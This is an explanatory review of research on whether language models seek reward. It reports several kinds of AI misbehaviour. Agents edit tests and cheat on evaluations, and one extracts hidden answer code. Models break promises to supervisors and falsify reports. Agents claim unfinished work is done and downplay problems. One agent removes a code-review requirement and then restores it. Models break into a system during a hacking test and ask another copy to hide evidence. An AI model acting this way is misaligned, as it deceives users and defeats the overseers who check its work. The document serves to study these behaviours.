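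The link weakened in more realistic settings. When the model worked in a simulated mailbox and the prompt stated that the harmful act was the only way to preserve its goal, it committed the harm in 45 percent of runs. The rate fell to 25 percent when the model had to infer this from messages that were already open, and to 3 percent when it also had to find the messages. In 84 percent of the runs in that last setting, the model never resolved the conflict, neither committing the harm nor refusing, so the low rate does not by itself show a strong preference against harm.

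### Unused ability and random error

A model may also pursue a goal without using its full abilities. Tom Everitt and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing a model's performance on a task with the performance its abilities, estimated from separate subtasks, should allow. Suppose a model's scores on measuring blocks and adding up their heights imply that it could build the tallest possible tower in 90 percent of attempts. If it succeeds in only 60 percent, lack of ability doesn't explain the shortfall.

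Most of the models tested fell short of their abilities in this way, and prompts that encouraged them to try harder had only a moderate effect. Since the goal came from the prompt, the study doesn't show which goals the models would have on their own. The shortfall does mean that we can't predict what a model will do from its goal and abilities alone, as we could if it were a perfect maximizer.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, asks whether models' mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like random failure. It divides the average squared error into two parts:

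error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The study defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

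Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning or acting. The effect of scale varied by experiment, but larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings. These results make it less likely that models fail on long tasks because they are steadily pursuing a hidden goal.

Larger models can rank outcomes more consistently and still have higher incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 3, and a large one has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1. The large model gives more consistent answers, but its incoherence is 67 percent, compared with 33 percent for the small one, because its squared bias is 12 times smaller while its variance is only 3 times smaller.

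### Training a model to be coherent

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked whether models can learn to make decisions by expected utility. In one of their examples, a model estimates the probability that a struggling student will drop out, then decides whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. Offering support has the lower expected cost if the probability is at least

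cost of unnecessary support / (cost of unnecessary support + cost of failing to help) = 100 / 1,100,

or about 9.1 percent. A model that estimates a 30 percent chance of dropping out but withholds support contradicts itself, whether or not 30 percent is accurate.

The researchers tested six small models. When asked for an immediate answer, each model contradicted its own stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions. Many also changed their probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs, even though the evidence about the student was the same.

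Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that combined each model's own probability with the decision it implied. Contradictions became less common in all six models, including on subjects that the training had not covered. But when training left out a whole way of describing the costs, such as bets and trades, models that answered immediately still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of decisions described that way. Training models to write out the calculation usually worked better. On unfamiliar descriptions, however, three of the six models trained this way did worse than they had before training, when the researchers simply told them to reason step by step.

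So developers can train a good deal of coherence into a model, and it partly extends to new cases. They can do this without reward, since these models learned by imitating worked examples. Coherent choices are therefore not evidence that a model is pursuing reward, or that it has any goal of its own. The prompt supplied the costs, so a model that had learned the procedure perfectly would reverse many of its decisions if someone swapped the two costs.

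Someone who thinks models have preferences could reply that people learn to be coherent too. A doctor who takes a course in decision analysis doesn't stop wanting patients to recover. But our evidence for what the doctor wants comes from things other than coherence, such as the effort they make for patients when nobody has told them what a recovery is worth.

Yamin and colleagues also tested what models do when the prompt leaves out one or both costs. Before training, models that answered immediately rarely noticed what was missing. After training, five of the six correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in at least 93 percent of cases, and they had learned not to decide without them. An agent with its own view of how bad it is for a student to drop out could have filled in the missing cost.

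## Do language models pursue reward itself?

Neither coherent choices nor good results show that a language model is pursuing reward. A model whose goal is to write a working program and a model whose goal is to get a good grade will both write a working program, as long as the grader rewards it. To tell them apart, researchers need a case where the two goals conflict, as in the choice between the pizza and the button press.

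Reading a model's written reasoning is a quick but unreliable way to tell whether it pursues reward itself. Turner (2025), in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, considers a model that writes about doing something to get higher reward. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating text about AI systems that reason this way. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Only wanting reward for its own sake matches the strongest form of the claim that reward is the model's motive.

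### An early test of reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a model would tamper with its own reward. Denison's team trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could score well on an early task by flattering a user's political views, and on a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The team then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. By Turner's count, it altered the reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

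Turner reads this as support for the forecast that reinforcement learning won't produce models that mainly pursue the reward signal. The model had practised gaming its tasks and could easily have tampered with the code that computes its reward, but it almost never did. That is fairly good evidence that this model had no strong desire for a high reward number. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking in general, because the model may rarely have considered tampering and because, as Turner acknowledges, a model can choose every action for the sake of reward without ever altering that code.

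Denison and colleagues emphasized that the model tampered at all, since a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. Their point is compatible with Turner's reading, because training on milder forms of gaming can occasionally lead to tampering without making reward the model's main goal.

### Turner's predictions

Turner has published two predictions about whether reinforcement learning will spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. The first would turn out wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication described a system that met three conditions:

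1. When it has a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward. It does this more than 70 percent of the time, across a variety of tasks.
2. The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told the system to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

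The second prediction is about the cause. A system that met all three conditions might only be acting out stories about AI systems obsessed with reward. The second prediction would therefore be wrong only if the first were wrong and there were also evidence against this explanation, such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

The condition about standard training excludes models that researchers deliberately train to seek reward. In 2025, for example, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about what reward models (models that score other models' answers) prefer, and it learned to act on those preferences. Their work is evidence that a language model can pursue reward, but not that standard training leads it to do so.

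### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believes its grader wants. They began with harmless choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in a single line, called a comprehension, or add the items one at a time in a loop, and either is fine for most purposes.

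The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the prompts did not mention these preferences. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

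rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

If the first copy writes comprehensions 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the user's preference would have a negative gap.

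The documents described only what graders and users preferred, not how AI systems responded, because a model might simply have imitated any response they described. It was also essential that graders and users had opposing preferences. In preliminary experiments, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt a grader's preferred style because it assumes that users like it too, but it has no reason to do so if it believes that users prefer the opposite.

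To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means a positive grader gap is not conclusive evidence of what a model was trained to pursue. Changes in the gap are more reliable, because any bias in the documents should affect the compared models similarly.

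### The growing influence of the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from the stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities and had received no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

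They then measured the style of each copy's code in 14 evaluations. Some were ordinary programming exercises, while others involved a conflict, such as whether to disable a system that monitored compliance. Before averaging the rates, they converted them to log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as much as a rise from 90 to 96 percent.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against each of the three other parties. The estimated probability that it grew rounded to 1.000 in each case. The pairings without a grader changed much less. We would expect them to change about as much if training had only made the model better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority the documents described.

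In one of the comparison pairings, the influence of users relative to EU law probably rose slightly too. The grader's gain was clear on short Python tasks, but its influence relative to users probably fell when the coding task came with an ethical dilemma.

Later checkpoints might also follow the grader more simply because they recall the documents more often. To test this, the researchers looked only at attempts in which the model's reasoning correctly recalled the invented preferences, and the gap still grew. But this check relies on little data. It kept at most 1.1 percent of the earliest checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten evaluations with built-in conflicts.

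A more serious difficulty is that the models almost never mentioned the other parties' preferences in their reasoning. They usually knew these preferences when asked directly, but while writing code they mostly recalled the grader's. So when a model seems to side with the grader against users, it may sometimes just not be thinking of users. Even so, if a model recalls which quotation marks its grader prefers and changes its code to match, its beliefs about the grader are guiding its behaviour, which is what Højmark and colleagues mean by reward-seeking.

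### Breaking a promise for the grader

Whether a model writes loops is unimportant, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but to obtain the necessary permissions it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped the two. The checkpoints broke their promise at these rates:

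| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew from small to large between the early and late checkpoints in a second task, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and broke it.

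The late checkpoint's 87 percent rate of promise-breaking was about the same before it had read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. The large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. This should affect both copies of a checkpoint, so the gap between them is still informative, but the individual percentages are not reliable estimates of how often the original model would break a promise.

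In the 9 percent condition, the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished no matter what. It therefore tended to go against the leadership's supposed wishes under both beliefs, by being honest in this condition and dishonest in the other. This pattern is more consistent with following the grader than with general dishonesty.

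### Models trained to cheat on tests

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should detect more in models that have learned to exploit their graders. Redwood Research supplied two such models, which it had trained on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both had learned to edit the test files.

On short Python tasks that involved choosing between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 in a version trained this way. The gap rose only from 2 points to 15 in a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently had the impression that this model learned less from its training.

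The invented documents did not mention editing test files, so these models had apparently learned more than a habit of editing tests. That habit alone would not explain why they responded to a grader's preference for comprehensions. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more responsive to graders in general, although the effect was much weaker in one of the two models.

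The original GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released to the public, had a gap of 33 points, so sensitivity to a grader is not confined to unfinished checkpoints. But the gap comes from a simple choice of style, so we can't infer from it how the model would act if pleasing the grader meant harming a user.

### Choosing a number for a score

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* presents a much simpler conflict. A user asks for an even number, but a field in the same prompt assigns a reward to odd numbers. The test requires no document training, so it can be run on the original checkpoints. The late o3 checkpoint followed the reward more often than either the early checkpoint or the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

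The model might have been responding to a conspicuous hint, regardless of whether it concerned reward. The experimenters tested this by renaming the field. When they called it "cost" or "loss", names for quantities that are normally minimized, the model stopped following it. With names like "score" or "grade", the model followed it more and more often as training went on. The model's behavior therefore depended on what the field meant.

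Confusion about what the user wanted doesn't fully explain the behavior either, because the late checkpoint still sometimes chose the rewarded number when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the experimenters didn't want it. It sometimes did so even when warned that a human would review its reasoning, in some cases after concluding that the warning was a bluff. It would also decode a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language.

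These results are impressive because the model gave up what the user had asked for to get a score. But the task is artificial, and the model considered almost every interpretation at length. It might have concluded that the field showed what the experimenters really wanted. The explicit instructions make this less likely, but a model that suspects a trick may not believe them.

Højmark and colleagues found that tests of this kind can detect reward-seeking but are bad at measuring how much it changes. When the prompt stated the preferences of graders, users and OpenAI's leadership, both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late checkpoint's preference was not consistently stronger than the early one's. Five other tests that stated or hinted at the conflict between these preferences also failed to rank the checkpoints consistently. With GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, adding a one-line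 label that suggested a hidden purpose reversed the result. The gap in the grader's favour fell from 40 points to −5 against users, and from 19 to −9 against the leadership.

According to Højmark and colleagues, more capable models recognize such prompts as tests and respond to what they think the tester wants. This explanation is plausible, but the o3 checkpoints rarely said that they recognized a test and then chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gap whether or not it recognized tests. The researchers trust the document method partly because it produced the increase they expected, and they concede that the prompt results fit more than one explanation. The claim that reward-seeking grew during o3's training therefore rests mainly on one method and one training run.

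### Reasoning about graders

The o3 checkpoints' written reasoning provides separate evidence. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to submit a safety survey might reason about whether a hidden check will compare its answers with earlier ones.

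Metagaming increased during o3's capabilities training, both in tests of safe behaviour and in difficult engineering tasks. In the safety tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage of training included no tasks of that kind. Metagaming also rose in a task where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

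A model can reason about what a grader will reward without trying to earn that reward. In the survey task, the model reasoned more and more about what would be rewarded, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up close to where it began, and successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of training. The increase in metagaming therefore shows that the model had the knowledge that reward-seeking requires, but we need the experiments on behaviour to find out whether it acted on that knowledge.

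Safety training did not reliably remove metagaming:

- *An impossible coding task.* Metagaming barely changed between the late checkpoint and the released model, falling from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of attempts.
- *A task that tempts the model to falsify records.* Metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent.
- *A test in which high scores would stop the model from being released.* Metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

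Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the apparent success in the second result came from the model learning to behave well for good reasons or from it no longer writing down its thoughts about graders.

Researchers can partly get around this by examining a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two reports from Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Anthropic described the effects as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage.

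### Reward as an end or as a means

Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish a model that values its grader's approval as an end from one that values it as a means, because both would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed.

In a discussion of the toy task, one commenter argued that the late checkpoint probably cared about reward on the current task, because a model with a secret long-term aim would avoid an obvious trick that revealed its misalignment. One of the task's creators replied that the checkpoint had received only capabilities training, so it had no reason to think that misbehaving would have bad consequences for it. The creator added that it might also reason, correctly, that developers wouldn't extensively retrain a model over something so minor. Or a model with a long-term aim might have learned a habit of going for the reward because this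 had worked so well in training. These good replies make the test less informative, but they give no positive evidence of a hidden aim.

Asking the model doesn't help much either. According to the same author, almost any question about reward made the checkpoint speculate at length about what its questioners wanted it to think. The author concluded that "we can't tell what" the model's motive is.

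Models may instead pursue something close to reward. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, accepts that some models try to pass tests by illegitimate means, but points out that they don't say they want to pass in order to raise the reward signal. One reply to Turner's 2025 essay suggests that o3 wants to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what graders check than to what users intend. On this view, o3 might tamper with the tests but would not overwrite its own reward if it could.

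The idea that models are trying to solve the task fits much of the cheating on tests, but it explains the experiments on style less well. Code with single quotation marks passes the same tests as code with double ones, so a model trying only to pass would have no reason to switch after reading about a grader's preferences. The idea can explain the switch only if the model treats pleasing the grader as part of the task, and then trying to solve the task is hardly different from seeking reward.

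Some who replied to Turner doubted that the remaining difference matters, since a model rarely gets the chance to overwrite its reward directly. Others disagreed, because developers who expected a model to value the signal itself would need to put more effort into protecting the signal and could worry less about which other goals the model had learned. The difference would matter more if future models kept learning after release, because they would still have a reward signal to seize.

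### How the findings compare with Turner's conditions

The o3 results are probably the strongest published challenge to Turner's first prediction, but they don't meet all of its conditions.

The first condition requires a system that usually chooses reward over completing the task. The late checkpoint's 87 percent is above the threshold of 70, but in that experiment the model gave up honesty to finish the task, which was the rewarded option. In the experiments on style, the model could complete the task either way. The toy task does require a choice between reward and completing the task, but it is only one kind of task, and the wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. In a wider set of tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of attempts.

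The results come closest to meeting the second condition, that the behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody had told o3 to maximize reward during its capabilities training. The document training came afterwards, and the documents described what graders reward without giving examples of models obeying the graders. The toy task didn't use these documents.

The findings fall furthest short of the third condition. A model that writes loops to suit its grader is earning reward in the ordinary way, not influencing the reward signal. Breaking the promise deceived the supervisor, not the grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, when the checkpoints could run commands, they looked for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. This comes closer to meeting the condition, but reading a grading script doesn't change the reward.

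No published result appears to have met all three conditions as of December 2026, so Turner's first prediction still stands. The second does too, since it can be wrong only if the first is. However, the third condition is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which requires only a reliable preference for reward over completing the task. A model that gave up every task for a higher score but never tampered with anything would be a reward optimizer by that definition, yet it wouldn't make Turner's first prediction wrong.

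## What models do in ordinary use

The evidence on reward-seeking so far comes from situations that researchers designed. Most people who use the same models write code or draft documents with them, and many rarely see similar behaviour.

### A model that cheated too often to measure

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model can complete half the time.

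METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which puts Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours. Counting them as successes puts it above 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

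One programmer who uses Sol almost every day wrote in 2026 that it essentially never cheats in that work, though these results might lead someone to expect it to try on every task. Much of the work is discussing how to design software, where there is no hidden answer to steal. But Sol also behaves well when the programmer asks it to write code, and doesn't alter the tests to make them pass.

The programmer suggests that models behave differently in "graded episodes", meaning self-contained tasks that look as if they will be scored, like those in training and benchmarks, much as a student may study the marking scheme before an exam but not look for one at work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, gives some support for this. Models detect or reason about evaluation at different rates in traditional tests than in real use, but at similar rates in simulated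 and real use. Models therefore seem to distinguish tests from real use, though this doesn't show that the distinction changes how often they cheat.

The programmer also found, in an informal comparison, that Claude models given a numerical score to raise fixated on it and produced solutions that scored well but missed the point. Their solutions were much better when they got the same scoring criteria as a description of what the programmer wanted, with no score. *Chasing the Public Score* describes a similar problem in ordinary work, where users supervised coding agents mainly by asking for a higher score on a file that included the correct answers. On a simple classification task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within ten rounds. The visible score may have caused this, but so may the repeated pressure from users.

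### Cheating and overselling in everyday coding

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, gives a much less favourable account of everyday use. Its author worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they often stopped before finishing large tasks, claimed the tasks were finished, and played down problems. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

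In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When the author asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it admitted that it hadn't.

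These are mostly one person's impressions, and the author says the usage was unusual. Many of the tasks were extremely difficult or hard to check, and the agents often worked alone for a long time. The programmer who saw no cheating talked with the model much more, so both accounts could be accurate.

The contrast could also arise because tasks in training and benchmarks tend to be long and unsupervised. A model that cheats on them may be responding to the difficulty or the lack of supervision instead of an expected score. Redwood's author found that cheating became more likely as agents put more work into a task, which fits this explanation.

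Measured rates are more useful than either account. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from its own work. It looked for two behaviours:

- *Overselling:* giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supported. In one session, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions for the user. The agent invented the user's decisions and recorded them as real.
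- *Monitor evasion:* weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. In another session, a project required a reviewer's approval before new code could go in. The agent removed the requirement, added its code and then restored the requirement.

Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to judge each session against detailed criteria, then used GPT-5.6 Sol to argue against every severe verdict to reduce false alarms. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent.

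If 1.9 percent of sessions include a severe case of monitor evasion, someone who runs 50 sessions has a 38 percent chance of never encountering one (0.981⁵⁰). A careful user could easily conclude that it never happens. Almost half of the cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set explicit rules for reviewing code. Many other sessions had no review process to evade.

The true rate of overselling could be higher, because omitted problems are harder to detect than false claims. Transluce also warns against using its data to compare models, since people gave different models different tasks.

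The study is good evidence that serious misbehaviour occurs in ordinary coding but is uncommon. It doesn't show that the agents were seeking reward. When they skipped checks, they often reasoned that doing so was "pragmatic" or that the change was too small to need a full review.

### Fixed habits and flexible pursuit

Reward can give a model a fixed habit that persists even when the model has evidence that the habit no longer serves any purpose. A model can also pursue reward flexibly, changing its behaviour when it learns that something else would be rewarded. The programmer who rarely saw cheating thinks that the annoying behaviour people notice in everyday use is mostly habit, and that the most serious cheating in tests is flexible pursuit of reward.

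We can distinguish a fixed habit from the pursuit of reward by changing what is rewarded and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the trainer tells the agent that takes one bite from every slice of pizza, because the first bite earns a button press, that only finished slices will now earn one. An agent with a fixed habit will keep taking single bites, while one that is pursuing reward, and understands and believes the trainer, will start finishing slices without retraining. Experiments on habits in rats work similarly, except that researchers make the food unappealing instead of changing how to earn it.

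OpenAI's models probably mention goblins so often out of habit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, they began mentioning goblins and other creatures unusually often with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit nevertheless spread to other conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

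A model that worked out what each grader rewarded would probably have mentioned goblins only in Nerdy conversations. The case isn't a clean test, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its training may have reinforced the habit again. The figures also show that a habit can depend heavily on context, so a model that misbehaves in one setting but not another isn't necessarily pursuing reward flexibly.

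Stylistic tics in Claude Fable 5 come closer to the test. Some users report that the model can explain exactly why a phrase annoys them and then use it again. But these tics may depend partly on what the model predicts a grader will like, since Anthropic weakened some of Fable's stylistic habits by suppressing its internal representation of the grader.

*Why do models task game* (2026) provides better evidence of flexible pursuit. It studies "task gaming", or doing something that only looks like completing the task. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. The model could run a test that measured both speed and appearance, but the automatic checks on submitted code measured neither. The model was instructed to submit its work if it succeeded and otherwise to undo its changes.

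In one attempt, the model noticed the gap in the automatic checks, but at first decided not to exploit it and undid changes that altered the chart. Much later, it cut the loading time to 143 milliseconds with a version that matched only 7.7 percent of the original output. It submitted this version without mentioning that the chart looked different. Only 2 of 77 attempts were like this, so the researchers used this one to study what had influenced the decision.

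The researchers found that the model's beliefs about oversight affected whether it gamed the task. In other experiments, its beliefs about how capable the grader was and whether partial success would earn points also had an effect. A fixed habit wouldn't explain this. The result agrees with the experiments in which o3 adapted its coding style to its beliefs about its grader. However, the researchers claim only that beliefs about oversight can drive task gaming, not that they explain most of it.

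They also found behaviour that looks more like habit. Some models kept improving code after being told that the task was closed and needed no more work. Continuing could earn them little, unless they doubted this. DeepSeek also used rough calculations to convince itself that it might have succeeded when it hadn't. A false report based on such reasoning may not be a deliberate attempt to deceive.

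Some of the rule-breaking during tests in 2026 was much more serious. *Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad* mentions a security incident that OpenAI reported in July, which occurred during an internal test of hacking ability. The models broke into an unfamiliar system to get a better result. This takes planning suited to that system, so a fixed habit doesn't explain it well. But the models may have been trying to solve the task by any means, rather than to obtain reward. For the test, OpenAI had also made them less likely to refuse hacking requests, so the incident is weak evidence of how often the released versions would do the same.

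### Why a reward-seeker might behave well

Critics of the programmer's account argue that good behaviour in ordinary use is compatible with reward-seeking. A grader might notice cheating and penalize it, so a model seeking reward might do honest work when it can and cheat only when it is stuck. This would explain why people who give models very hard tasks see more cheating.

Developers may also train models on realistic conversations and have other models grade the responses against detailed criteria. If a model can't easily guess or exploit those criteria, the best way to score well may be to do what the user wants. Such a model could seek reward in every conversation while seeming to care only about the user.

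These arguments are plausible, so good behaviour in ordinary use is only weak evidence against the motive claim. It does count against the cruder claim that models take every available shortcut. To test the subtler claim, the critics need to say in advance when cheating would earn more reward, then show that models cheat more in those cases.

The programmer accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but how much of their ordinary behaviour this explains is still disputed. Redwood's author complained that Opus 4.5 kept inventing new excuses to stop early. When it had to state that it had completed a checklist before it could exit, it sometimes did so falsely. This behaviour is hard to classify, because finding ways around each obstacle looks flexible, but continuing to stop early when the user clearly disliked it looks like habit.

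Redwood Research describes the models as seeking "apparent success", but thinks that much of this behaviour, perhaps most, comes from a jumble of motivations that worked well in training. That is closer to shard theory than to the pursuit of a single reward.

### What users don't see

People choose which tasks to give models and tend to stop giving them the ones that go badly, so their experience is a biased sample of what the models would do. The Redwood author's experience is biased in the opposite direction, because it comes from the hardest tasks, where cheating is most likely. Transluce's measurements cover many more sessions, but only in coding and only on tasks that people chose.

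Safeguards may also hide some attempts to cheat. If a released model starts to do something that looks like hacking, a filter may block it, and the user may see only an unexplained refusal. The programmer who rarely saw cheating also rarely triggered these filters, so hidden attempts are unlikely to explain that case. But other users report triggering them constantly.

A model's visible misbehaviour can fall without its motives improving. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

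Even a complete record of what a model did can fit several motives. The agent that removed the review requirement may have wanted to finish the job, or expected a grader to reward finished work. It may also have had a habit of removing whatever blocked its code. Researchers could test this by replaying the session with one change, telling the agent that its grader penalizes unreviewed code. If the agent believed this and still removed the requirement, that would be evidence against its working for the grader. If it waited for the review, it might be working for either the grader or the user, so the researchers would also need a test in which the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, as in the o3 experiments.
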